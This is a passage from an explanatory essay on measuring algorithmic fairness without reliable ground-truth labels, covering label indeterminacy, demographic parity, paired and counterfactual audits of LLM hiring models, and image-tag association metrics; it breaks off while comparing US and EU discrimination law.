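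A young applicant might still complain that they would have a better chance if they were older. Souverain and Égré reply that this is true only if growing older also means earning more. They think the right comparison for judging the algorithm is with an older person who has the same income, and who would have almost the same chance.

The reply depends on what the label records. In the hiring example, someone giving this reply would tell a rejected applicant from Group 2 that the model also rejects people from Group 1 whom the managers turned down. This is true, but 30 of the people rejected in Group 2 could do the job, and the managers turned down nobody in Group 1 who could. Comparing applicants with the same label therefore leaves the managers' prejudice in the comparison.

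Souverain and Égré accept this limit. They describe the "good risk" and "bad risk" labels in a well-known German credit dataset as evaluative and dependent on the judge. If the judge underrated women, a model that satisfies equalized odds will also select too few women. The two sides therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both would reject equalized odds when the labels are biased evaluations, and they differ mostly on how many labels used in practice are evaluations.

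The term "preserving" also needs care because the definition concerns a perfect classifier, but many imperfect ones satisfy the same criteria. A lottery that gives everyone a 45% chance of a job satisfies equalized odds and preserves nothing of the managers' decisions. A model with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups would select 52 people from Group 1 and 31 from Group 2, a gap of 21 percentage points, compared with 30 under the managers. Under equalized odds, the more the model agrees with the managers, the more of their gap it reproduces, so making the model more "accurate" also widens the gap. Predictive parity is stricter here. The lottery fails it because 60% of the people it selects in Group 1 have a positive label, compared with only 30% in Group 2.

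### Questions with more than one right answer

Hiring records at least contain one decision per person. A platform that asks several people whether a remark is toxic has to combine their answers into one label, and doing so may create a difference between groups.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this in language model evaluation. Developers often use one language model to grade another's output, and they test the grader against a "gold label" that combines several people's ratings. Guerdan and colleagues separate three reasons why these ratings differ. People may interpret the question differently, make mistakes, or find two answers reasonable but have to pick one.

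The effect of having to pick is easy to calculate if we leave out mistakes. Imagine a remark for which 20% of raters would accept only "toxic", 30% only "not toxic", and 50% either answer. If f is the chance that someone who would accept either picks "toxic", then

share answering "toxic" = 20% + 50% × f

When f is 0.8, 60% of raters answer "toxic", so the majority label is "toxic". When f is 0.2, only 30% do, and the label is "not toxic", even though the raters hold the same views in both cases. If they give one group of authors the benefit of the doubt and not another, equally debatable remarks will receive different labels. A classifier that reproduces those labels perfectly will satisfy equalized odds.

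The platform can let raters tick every answer they find reasonable, or add "maybe" as an option. It would then learn that 70% accept "toxic" and 80% accept "not toxic", but it would still have to decide what to do with the remark. It would remove the remark if its rule covers anything most raters accept as toxic, but keep it if the rule requires most raters to accept only "toxic", because only 20% do. Guerdan and colleagues describe the cut-off for such decisions as a matter of policy. Once the platform has set one, equalized odds measures whether the classifier applies the policy equally well to each group, which is useful, though the policy itself may be unfair.

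How people collect and combine ratings can change practical conclusions. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models rate the toxicity of online comments. The usual tests selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one selected by tests that allowed several right answers.

### Recovery after cardiac arrest

Intensive care provides the best evidence on facts that an intervention has made unknowable. Patients resuscitated after their hearts stop often remain in a coma. If the doctors see no chance of recovery, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, which seems to confirm the doctors' prediction. Software that learns from such deaths can repeat the doctors' mistakes.

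In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) studied 2,676 patients at a US hospital. For 1,650 of them (61.7%), nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. The researchers use "label indeterminacy" for cases where some labels are unknowable and there is no principled way to choose among methods of filling them in. A panel of 38 international experts had reviewed the records of most of these patients and estimated their chances of recovery.

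The researchers trained ten models that differed only in how they handled the unknown outcomes. Six of the ten show the range. The middle column gives the probability that a model ranks a random patient who recovered above one who did not:

| Treatment of patients with unknown outcomes | Ranking of patients with known outcomes | Share of unknown-outcome patients given a chance of 1% or less |
| --- | --- | --- |
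| Leave them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Assume that none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar known patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use the average of three experts | 0.927 | 6.9% |
| Use the most optimistic of three experts | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Use the experts only where all three saw a chance of 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |

Doctors often use 1% as the threshold for considering withdrawal, so the last column matters a great deal. Yet the ten models ranked patients with known outcomes almost equally well, with scores from 0.921 to 0.927, so a hospital that tested them in the normal way would have no reason to prefer one.

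For 323 patients, or 19.6% of those with unknown outcomes, at least one of the ten models predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less and another predicted more than 10%. Rescaling the predictions would not remove the disagreement, because the models also ranked patients differently. For 74 patients, at least one model ranked the patient in the bottom third and at least one other ranked the same patient in the top third. The models disagreed less about patients with known outcomes, so the usual variation between models does not fully explain these differences.

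Each method rests on an assumption that nobody can check or that is probably false. Leaving out the patients whose treatment was withdrawn is sound only if they resemble the others, but doctors withdrew treatment because these patients seemed worse. Assuming that none of them would have recovered treats the doctors as always right, which would leave little need for software to improve on their judgment.

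An expert panel can supply labels when the true outcome is unknown, but its members may disagree. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, describe a panel that took more than 1,000 hours of experts' time. Of 1,431 patients with unknown outcomes, the experts agreed that 36.2% had less than a 1% chance of recovery and that 15.9% had at least a 1% chance. They disagreed about the remaining 47.9%.

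There are some reasons to trust the experts' estimates, which barely changed when the experts saw 34 cases again at least a year later. The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and no expert put any of these patients' chances of recovery at 25% or below. But this tests only whether experts recognise clear recoveries. For the other patients there is nothing to compare the estimates with, and the experts trained in hospitals where patients die after doctors withdraw treatment. Elmer and colleagues add that experts may reason from such different views that the average of their estimates could be "a nonsensical quantity".

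The researchers did not collect data on race because the hospital's records of it were unreliable, but their figures for men and women show how label indeterminacy affects a fairness comparison. Of the 936 women, 211 recovered and 566 have unknown outcomes. Of the 1,455 men, 409 recovered and 865 have unknown outcomes. The share who recovered, or would have with continued treatment, is therefore between 23% and 83% for women and between 28% and 88% for men. If everyone with an unknown outcome counts as a non-recovery, men recover more often. That difference would disappear if, among patients with unknown outcomes, about 9% of the women and none of the men would have recovered. This is unlikely, but the only evidence against it is the experts' opinion, with most of their estimates at or below 1%.

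In an August 2026 follow-up, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues looked for a better way to test such models. They used data from 2,497 patients from the same research programme, 1,429 of whom had unknown outcomes. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from about 60% of those 1,429. The others died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest before anyone could tell whether they would wake up.

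Shen and colleagues give each model two sets of results. For known outcomes, they report its ranking and its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. For unknown outcomes, they report how far its predictions are from the experts' average:

| Model | Ranking, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
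| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderately adjusted towards the experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strongly adjusted towards the experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The adjusted models also gave extra weight to patients known not to have recovered. All three models rank patients equally well, so a test of ranking alone would miss the differences in their predictions. For patients with unknown outcomes, the first predicts much higher chances of recovery than the experts did. The third model's predictions are close to the experts' mainly because it predicts low chances for almost everyone, including people who recovered. Among patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered. Predicting 68% for each of them would give a Brier score of 0.218, which is better than the third model's score.

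A hospital can use the two sets of results to choose a compromise, but it cannot tell from them which model is right about the patients with unknown outcomes. Shen and colleagues say that the experts' estimates are not ground truth, and they do not claim to have solved label indeterminacy.

### Several sets of labels

If no single set of labels is right, an auditor could calculate the criteria for several sets and report all the results. Suppose there are two groups with 100 posts each. In each group, 20 posts are clearly toxic, 60 are clearly harmless, and annotators are evenly split over the other 20. A classifier is right about all the clear cases, and it flags 4 of the disputed posts in Group 1 and 16 in Group 2.

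| Treatment of disputed posts | True positive rate, Groups 1 and 2 | False positive rate, Groups 1 and 2 | Equalized odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as toxic | 60% and 90% | 0% and 0% | fails |
| Count them as harmless | 100% and 100% | 5% and 20% | fails |
| Count each as half toxic, half harmless | 73% and 93% | 3% and 11% | fails |
| Leave them out | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% | passes |

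Reporting all four rows is clearly better than reporting only the last one. The classifier treats the groups very differently, and leaving out the disputed posts completely hides that difference. A result that stays the same under several defensible sets of labels is also harder to dismiss.

But an auditor cannot try every possible set of labels. Any classifier that gets the clear cases right will pass under some set. For example, if someone labelled as toxic exactly the disputed posts that the classifier flagged, the classifier would be perfect in both groups. The auditor therefore needs a short list of labelling methods and a reason for each. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend reporting the method, the reason for choosing it, its assumptions and whether anyone has checked them, and any arbitrary choices.

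The third row keeps the annotators' disagreement instead of settling it. Its true positive rate is the chance that the classifier flagged a randomly chosen post, given that a randomly chosen annotator called that post toxic. This rate still measures agreement, now with a random annotator instead of the majority, and it depends on whom the platform hired. The figure of one half describes the annotators, so we should not read it as a 50% probability that the post is toxic, as we could read a 50% chance that a borrower will repay.

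Whether disagreement among annotators is worth keeping depends on its source. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical framework that divides it into parts due to the item, the annotator, the particular occasion, and the relation between annotator and item. A developer can improve the dataset if the items are merely ambiguous, but if people interpret them differently, a single label would erase a real difference in viewpoint. The framework can help tell these situations apart, but it does not determine whose viewpoint a system should follow.

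Flag rates on the disputed posts can also be compared without deciding whether the posts are toxic. The classifier flags 20% of them in Group 1 and 80% in Group 2. This comparison tests conditional statistical parity, with "annotators disagree" as the conditioning factor, and the gap is the same in every row of the table. The gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the disputed posts in one group may be harsher than those in the other, but it is a reason to check these posts for it. Schoeffer and colleagues similarly recommend measuring medical models' performance where outcomes are known and comparing the models' predictions where they are not.

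They also suggest changing what the system predicts. It could predict how experts judged similar patients, or whether the experts disagreed, instead of a patient's chance of recovery. These labels exist, so a hospital could check whether the predictions are equally accurate for men and women. The result would concern the experts' opinions, which would be clear to a doctor who reads that two out of three experts saw some hope for similar patients.

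## Is demographic parity a sound choice without reliable labels?

An auditor can compare how often a classifier flags disputed posts in two groups without deciding which posts are toxic. Demographic parity applies the same idea to everyone, since it requires equal selection rates and makes no use of the true outcome. Ruf and Detyniecki recommend it when the labels can't be trusted, and so do Makhlouf and colleagues. The case for it rests on three premises:

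1. Anyone with the list of decisions can compute it.
2. It does not inherit errors in the labels.
3. It is the right requirement if the groups are equal in whatever the decision is meant to reward.

The first premise is nearly true, but the auditor also has to know which group each person belongs to and decide who counts as an applicant. The researchers who studied US tax audits could only estimate people's groups. If a bank's advertising puts off half of the people in Group B who would otherwise apply, its approval rate for the group does not include those people.

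The second premise is true of measuring parity but only partly true of a system that satisfies it. Parity determines what share of each group a firm selects, but the firm still needs another way to choose which people. Suppose a developer trains a model on a firm's past hiring decisions and then adjusts the cut-offs until men and women have equal selection rates. If the managers who made those decisions avoided women who had taken a career break, the adjusted model will select more women but still rank the ones with career breaks last.

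Most of the weight falls on the third premise.

### Two assumptions about the groups

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) provides the usual framework for discussing this question. It separates the qualities a decision ought to depend on (the construct space) from the data used to represent them (the observed space). For example, a college may want to admit determined students but have only their answers to a questionnaire about determination. The decisions form a third space.

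Nobody can observe the construct space, so any claim about it has to start with an assumption. The two worldviews that Ruf and Detyniecki borrowed are such assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that the distance between any two people in the data is within a small number ε of the real distance, and "we're all equal" means that the groups have almost the same distribution of the qualities that matter, whatever the data show.

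Friedler and colleagues prove that parity guarantees non-discrimination under the second assumption. Their measure of discrimination, group skew, is the distortion between groups divided by the distortion within them. If the groups nearly coincide in reality and parity makes them nearly coincide in the decisions, the process can't have moved them far apart. The guarantee doesn't hold without that assumption. If one group is better qualified and biased data exaggerate its lead, parity removes the real lead along with the exaggeration. Friedler and colleagues count this as discrimination against the better-qualified group.

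People often present the two assumptions as opposites, but both can be true and both can be false:

| | The groups are equal | The groups differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The data are accurate | The data show no gap, so parity asks for little change | Parity overrides a real difference |
| The data are distorted | Parity corrects the distortion | Parity may correct too much or too little |

The case in the bottom right cell is probably common. Police records can exaggerate a real difference in offending between groups, in which case neither the recorded gap nor a gap of zero is correct.

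Without the missing labels, we can't tell which cell we are in. The imaginary bank's records, for example, are consistent with a base rate of 50% in both groups. In that case, 10 of the 50 people refused in Group A (20%) and 26 of the 70 refused in Group B (37%) would have repaid. These figures will seem plausible to someone who suspects the loan officers of prejudice but not to someone who trusts them, and the records fit either view. Yeom and Tschantz (2018) make the same point about reoffending in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*. The true rate usually can't be measured, so anyone reasoning about discrimination has to assume something about it.

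Makhlouf and colleagues argue that when nobody knows how much reoffending differs by race, it is best to treat all groups as if their rates were the same. This is a reasonable default when no evidence points either way. But not knowing the size of a gap isn't evidence that the gap is zero, and there is often some evidence, such as a survey on drug use or a medical reason for a disease to be more common in one group.

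### What parity costs if the groups differ

The bank's true base rates were 50% and 30%. If it adopts parity, it can approve more people in Group B, approve fewer in Group A, or do both. The lower number of repayers in the table applies if the bank picks extra approvals at random from the people it had refused, or extra refusals at random from the people it had approved. The higher number applies if it picks perfectly.

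| Policy | Group A: approved, of whom repay | Group B: approved, of whom repay | Precision, A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present policy | 50, of whom 40 | 30, of whom 24 | 80% and 80% |
| Raise Group B to 50 | 50, of whom 40 | 50, of whom 26 to 30 | 80% and 51% to 60% |
| Lower Group A to 30 | 30, of whom 24 to 30 | 30, of whom 24 | 80% to 100% and 80% |
| Set both to 40 | 40, of whom 32 to 40 | 40, of whom 25 to 30 | 80% to 100% and 62% to 75% |

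Group B contains only 30 people who would repay, so with 50 approvals its precision can't exceed 60%, even with a perfect model. Cutting Group A's approvals to 30 avoids the extra defaults, but it turns away at least 10 people who would have repaid, without helping Group B. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, list it among the main weaknesses of fairness criteria that demand equal rates.

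They also object that such criteria compare decisions and ignore how the decisions affect people. Suppose a borrower gains one unit from a loan they repay and loses one unit if they default. Under the present policy, Group A gains 40 − 10 = 30 units and Group B gains 24 − 6 = 18. If the bank raises Group B to 50 approvals, the group gains only 30 − 20 = 10 units, even if the bank picks perfectly. Equal approvals would then widen the gap between the groups from 12 units to 20. The extra loans help Group B overall only if the loss from a default is less than 6/14, or 43%, of the gain from a repaid loan.

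Equal selection rates mean equal benefit when a positive decision is worth the same to everyone, whatever the true outcome. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proves this for conditional statistical parity, the version of demographic parity that compares only people with the same legitimate characteristics. A free bus pass comes close to meeting the equal-worth condition, but a loan doesn't, because its value to the borrower depends on whether they can repay it.

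These calculations all use the true base rates, which the bank doesn't know, so defenders of parity can fairly object to them. If 50 people in Group B would repay, the present policy approves 24 of them, a true positive rate of 48% compared with 80% in Group A, and raising approvals to 50 could correct that without lowering precision. But the lack of base rates weakens the case for parity just as much. The bank has to weigh the harm of imposing parity on groups with different repayment rates against the harm of leaving groups with equal repayment rates with unequal approval rates, and it can't measure either. Lending to a few refused applicants chosen by lottery would reduce this uncertainty more than further argument could.

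Another objection is that parity treats similar people differently. With separate cut-offs, the bank may approve someone in Group B and refuse someone in Group A with an identical file. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, thinks this disagreement is about assumptions. If the data understate Group B's ability to repay, two people with identical files are not equally good risks, and treating them alike would be a mistake. Someone who believes the data would treat them alike, and can also find a group criterion that matches that belief.

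### Careful selection in one group only

Even if the groups are equal, parity doesn't ensure that a decision-maker picks the right people. The bank could choose 50 borrowers carefully in Group A and 50 at random in Group B. The approval rates would match, but 40 of the 50 borrowers in Group A would repay, compared with about 15 in Group B.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes how a malicious firm can satisfy demographic parity by deliberately selecting unqualified members of a group, then cite their poor results as a reason to stop selecting from it. The paper calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. It also describes a milder variant in which firms that expect an audit invite enough minority candidates to interview but take less care to invite the best ones.

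This can happen without bad faith. In another of their examples, the most talented students in one culture study science and engineering, while those in another study finance. A recruiter who knows only the second culture looks for an economics background in everyone, and so meets parity but picks the weaker candidates from the first culture.

Makhlouf and colleagues show that parity can also conceal a disadvantage for the better-qualified group. In their example, ten men and ten women apply for engineering jobs, and a system selects six of each. Three of the men and four of the women are qualified, but the system rejects two of the qualified women, even though all four could have been among the six women it selected. An auditor who checked only the selection rates would have missed this error, although parity did not cause it.

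*On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) argues that this problem is easily remedied by requiring the decision-maker to maximise utility subject to parity. Careless or malicious selection in any group then lowers total utility, so the best policy selects carefully in every group. This answers the objection when someone can measure utility. But the bank's utility depends on who repays and the firm's on who does the job well, and the lack of these labels was the reason for choosing parity. A model trained to maximise utility on faulty labels will select carefully for whatever the labels record. The remedy is therefore weakest when labels are missing or faulty, which is when people most often recommend parity.

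### Does an unjust cause justify parity?

Friedler and colleagues also allow "we're all equal" to mean that the groups differ but the decision-maker should treat them as if they didn't. For example, a college might hold that applicants aren't responsible for the quality of their local school and refuse to let its effects count against them. On this reading, parity can be required even when every label is correct.

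*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) retells an example about credit from Binns. Suppose the records show that women repay loans less often than men. One explanation is that lenders let men pay late without recording a default, so the records are wrong. Another is that women are more often single parents and have less money to spare, so the records are right. Binns argues that if the second cause is also unjust, a lender should consider demographic parity in that case too.

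Hertweck and colleagues test this reasoning by splitting "we're all equal" into two claims, that groups have equal potential at birth and that they have equal abilities by the time of the decision. They use "life's bias" for the influences that can turn equal potential into unequal abilities. For instance, members of a poorer group may have to take odd jobs while others do unpaid internships, and so end up less qualified. Hertweck and colleagues argue that parity is not always justified when groups have equal potential and either the measurements are biased or life's bias is unjust, and that it can be justified when these conditions aren't met.

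Their first counterexample concerns a severe disorder that begins before birth. It is more common in one group only because discrimination has forced mothers in that group to live near polluting factories. A treatment during pregnancy cures the disorder but causes monthly migraines. Software that predicts perfectly which babies need the treatment selects more people from the polluted area, which violates parity, and the difference has an unjust cause. Yet nobody could want another outcome for themselves. Equalising the rates would mean withholding the treatment from someone who needs it or giving migraines to someone who doesn't need to be treated.

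In the second counterexample, drones rescue people from a flood. One group lives mostly in the city and the other in the suburbs, and a flight to the city is more likely to save someone. A system that maximises the number of rescues gives city residents perhaps ten times the chance of survival. Nobody is to blame for where they live, and the segregation arose from harmless preferences, so there is no injustice to correct. Hertweck and colleagues still think fairness requires equal chances, though they would balance this against the number of lives saved and would not require full parity. They admit this example is less decisive than the first.

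The first example is persuasive, but it assumes a perfect predictor, which nobody can build or verify when the labels are missing. It is a reason not to use parity as a remedy for injustice when the truth is known. The second example applies more directly, because everyone in the flood needs rescue, so no label is needed to separate those with a claim from those without. Baumann and colleagues call the feature that separates them a claim differentiator. Equal opportunity uses the true outcome for this purpose, while parity uses no claim differentiator at all. Parity therefore makes most sense when everyone in the pool has the same claim to what is being handed out.

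Giving a single parent in Binns's example a loan on the usual terms adds a debt to the original injustice if they can't repay it. Lower instalments or a longer term might deal with the cause, but parity in approvals doesn't require the lender to offer either.

### Measuring a gap or imposing equality

Most of these objections are to requiring a system to satisfy parity, and they are much weaker against measuring selection rates and asking why they differ.

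Souverain and Égré built this distinction into their software. It first compares selection rates for every feature in the data and issues an alert when the ratio between two groups exceeds a limit set by the user. In their census data, it flagged a gap between people under 29 and people aged 29 to 37. This alert led to a difference in error rates, which selection rates can't measure. The uncorrected model wrongly predicted high earnings for 20% of the low earners in the older group and only 2% of those in the younger one. The correction then evened out these error rates.

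That second step needed correct labels. Without them, a team that finds a gap can still check whether the groups applied for different things, whether one input accounts for most of the gap, and whether that input measures the same thing in both groups. It can also collect a few outcomes for people it would normally refuse. Any of these may explain the gap or reveal a fault, whereas moving the cut-offs until the gap disappears would hide the evidence. Equal rates also need some investigation, since a bank could choose applicants at random in one group and never trigger an alert, as long as it approved both groups at the same rate.

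Demographic parity is a sound constraint if there is independent evidence that the groups are equal, or if everyone has the same claim to the benefit and the benefit doesn't depend on the missing outcome. An organisation may also openly decide to disregard a difference it believes is real, but it should then be ready to defend the consequences. Missing labels alone don't justify parity, but they don't make the existing decisions fair either, so a team that rejects parity still has to justify the gap it leaves in place. Laws often use selection rates as a first warning that such a gap needs justification.

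### Comparing people who are alike

Conditional statistical parity is meant to separate acceptable gaps from unacceptable ones without labels. Suppose Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 60 in Group A and 20 in Group B have high incomes. In both groups, the bank approves 70% of high-income applicants and 20% of low-income applicants. It therefore approves 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50% of Group A and 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30% of Group B. Demographic parity fails by 20 points, but conditional parity holds exactly, and income accounts for the whole gap.

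A factor can account for a gap without justifying it, as when an employer sets a needlessly high educational requirement. The bank has to show that income is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, and it can't do this from the approval data. A factor can also reflect someone's earlier biased judgement. If a firm compares only employees with the same performance rating, and managers underrate women, the bias in the ratings will distort the comparison.

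Adding factors makes the groups more alike but smaller. Five factors with four levels each produce 1,024 combinations, so a bank with 200 applicants would have hardly anyone to compare. The bank would also find it harder to defend every factor.

### Changing only the name

A paired test uses two applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, usually a name. Economists have long sent such pairs to employers. Because the qualifications are the same in each pair, the test doesn't require knowing whether the applicant would do the job well.

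In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this with 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model played a hiring manager, read one profile at a time, and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer so that the answers would not vary by chance.

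Only pairs with different answers say anything about the gap:

| Model | Yes answers | Only the White name gets a yes | Only the Black name gets a yes | Gap (positive favours White names) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 points |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 points |
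| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 points |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 points |

The oldest model favoured White names by more than the 1.6-point gap that a large field experiment found among US employers. None of the 13 later models did. Seven clearly favoured Black names, two favoured them by a margin that is not significant after correcting for the number of tests, and four showed no significant gap. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points.

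Gao and colleagues see a reversal between generations of models and suspect that developers' efforts to make models behave well went too far at first and then stabilized. The later results are consistent enough, but the earlier generation is a single model, and the experiment doesn't test the cause.

GPT-oss-120b has almost no gap, yet the middle columns show that changing the name changed its answer in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total. It accepted so few applicants that over 40% of the White-named applicants it accepted had a Black-named twin whom it rejected, and the reverse was just as common. Two different White names might also have produced different answers, and the test did not compare names within a group, so it is unclear how much of this is noise. Still, an applicant whose interview depends on a name has grounds for complaint, even if equally many people in the other group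 do too.

The result can also depend on which decision the test examines. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, for two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary, among other tasks. All five models' average estimates were higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. In the role of an ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries $899 higher for men, although it invited women to interview more often than men in the test by Gao and colleagues.

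The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, because Keita and colleagues changed more than the name. For example, they described male applicants as "decisive" and female applicants as "empathetic". When they gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert. Using more cues makes the résumés more realistic, but it also makes it harder to tell which cue affected the estimate.

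A paired comparison can also miss an effect that both versions share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names against the same résumés without names. Adding a name, whether male or female, lowered one model's scores for an underqualified candidate and raised another model's scores for a well-qualified one. A test that compared only the male and female versions could have found no difference in either case.

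The main weakness of a paired test is that it can't detect an unreasonable requirement that one group meets less often, because it keeps qualifications equal. A model that rejects everyone without ten years of unbroken employment would pass, because it ignores names. It would also reject more women if women take more career breaks, and the test wouldn't show whether the job requires such a record.

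To look for this, Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, built 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations in which education, experience, names and home states vary with gender and race roughly as they do in the US population. They then split the total effect of gender on a model's score into parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Education and years of experience count as qualifications, and name and home state count as proxies. The effects can offset each other. If a model adds 3 points for being a man, but men lose 3 points for weaker qualifications, men and women have the same average score. In 6 of 120 evaluations, the direct and indirect effects were both present and nearly cancelled out, so comparing average scores would not have revealed either effect. In 53 of the 120, qualifications and proxies both had an effect.

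Yu and colleagues still found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 evaluations where the résumé had no photograph and stated neither gender nor race. They conclude that models infer the missing information from the rest of the résumé. A model can respond only to its input, so part of this "direct" effect may come from details that the analysis simplified, such as the exact first name. The researchers also stress that sorting features into qualifications and proxies is a judgement about what is fair. For example, home state may be irrelevant to an office job but matter for one that requires a local licence.

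### What would have happened in another group

Counterfactual fairness asks for a more ambitious comparison. For a person in Group B with file x, it requires

P(Ŷ(A) = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(Ŷ(B) = 1 | X = x, G = B)

where Ŷ(A) is the decision this person would have received as a member of Group A, and Ŷ(B) the decision as a member of Group B. To compute the left side, an auditor uses a causal model to infer the person's underlying characteristics from the file, changes the group, works out how the rest of the file would have changed as a result, and applies the decision rule to the new file.

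Suppose a firm interviews everyone with at least seven years' experience and rejects a woman with six. The firm passes a paired test because it would also reject a man with six years. Now suppose an auditor uses a causal model in which she lost two years of work because, as a woman, she was left to care for her children. Under this model, she would have had eight years' experience and an interview if she were a man, so the firm fails. A second auditor, who thinks gender did not shorten her career, would leave the six years unchanged and pass the firm.

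Both auditors have the same data, and nobody can observe how the same woman's career would have gone if she were a man. The criterion avoids the need for the missing label but requires a causal model that may be just as uncertain. Yu and colleagues had to make causal assumptions even for artificial résumés. For example, they assumed that a first name depends only on gender and age, and a surname only on race, although first names in the United States also vary with race.

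The effort can be worthwhile because it forces people to say which effects of group membership they object to. Some versions exempt certain causal paths, so that an employer may respond to differences in training but not in names. Choosing these exemptions serves the same purpose as choosing the legitimate factors in conditional parity. An auditor without trustworthy labels or an agreed causal model can report the results under several models, as with several sets of labels.

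### Gaps between image tags

Software that tags photographs has a practical problem with labels as well as a philosophical one. It may choose among thousands of tags, and no one can check them all. Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, propose to look only at which tags the software tends to use together. For any measure of association A, the gap for the tag "bike" is

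gap = A(woman, bike) − A(man, bike)

A large gap means that the software connects the tag with one gender. The simplest choice for A is the share of pictures tagged "woman" that also have the tag "bike", which turns the gap into the difference that demographic parity compares. Another choice is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two tags occur together than they would by chance:

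PMI(x, y) = ln[P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))]

The PMI gap simplifies to the logarithm of the ratio of the tag's share among women to its share among men. Aka and colleagues prefer a normalised version (nPMI), which divides each PMI by −ln P(x, y) and so reduces the weight of rare combinations.

The choice matters a great deal when some tags are common and others rare. Suppose that "woman" and "man" each appear on 10% of pictures, and consider two tags that appear only on those pictures:

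| | Share among women | Share among men | Difference | PMI gap | nPMI gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common tag | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Rare tag | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.027 points | 2.30 | 0.22 |

Only the common tag seems to matter when disparity is measured by the difference in shares. The rare tag is far worse under PMI, although its ratio may come from a few pictures. The two disparities are similar in size under nPMI.

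Aka and colleagues found the same pattern in Open Images, a public collection with nearly 20,000 possible tags. The 100 tags with the largest differences in shares each appeared on at least 6,104 pictures, while the 100 with the largest PMI gaps appeared on between 15 and 10,551. The tags most skewed towards women included "Happiness" and "Fashion" when ranked by difference in shares, and "Treggings" and "Boho-chic" when ranked by PMI. The nPMI list included common tags such as "Long Hair" and rare ones such as "Boho-chic". A developer who can inspect only the top 100 tags would therefore investigate quite different problems depending on which measure they used.

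None of these measures shows whether a tag is correct. If the women in the collection wear more lipstick than the men, accurate software will produce a gap for "Lipstick". The software also assigns the tags "woman" and "man", so if it tagged a man with long hair as a woman, that would strengthen the apparent link between women and long hair. A person has to look at the pictures to see whether the tags are correct, but the ranking reduces thousands of tags to a list short enough to check.

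Aka and colleagues leave open whether nPMI would help with decisions that have few possible outcomes, such as loans. For the imaginary bank, the PMI gap is ln(50% ÷ 30%) = 0.51, which is just the logarithm of the ratio of its approval rates.

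## What do laws and public audits use when the truth is missing?

A court hearing a complaint about a firm's hiring will never learn how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. Discrimination law addresses this by splitting the case into steps and specifying who has to prove what at each step.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to an employer that required workers to have a high school education or pass an intelligence test. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. But the requirements shut out Black workers more often than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well, so the Court ruled them unlawful. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact.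 The European Union has a similar doctrine, indirect discrimination, which covers rules such as a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits.

The table sets out the US steps as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, describes them, and the EU steps as described in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*:

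| Step | United States (employment) | European Union | Needs the true outcome? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disadvantage | The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact | The claimant shows that a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage | no |
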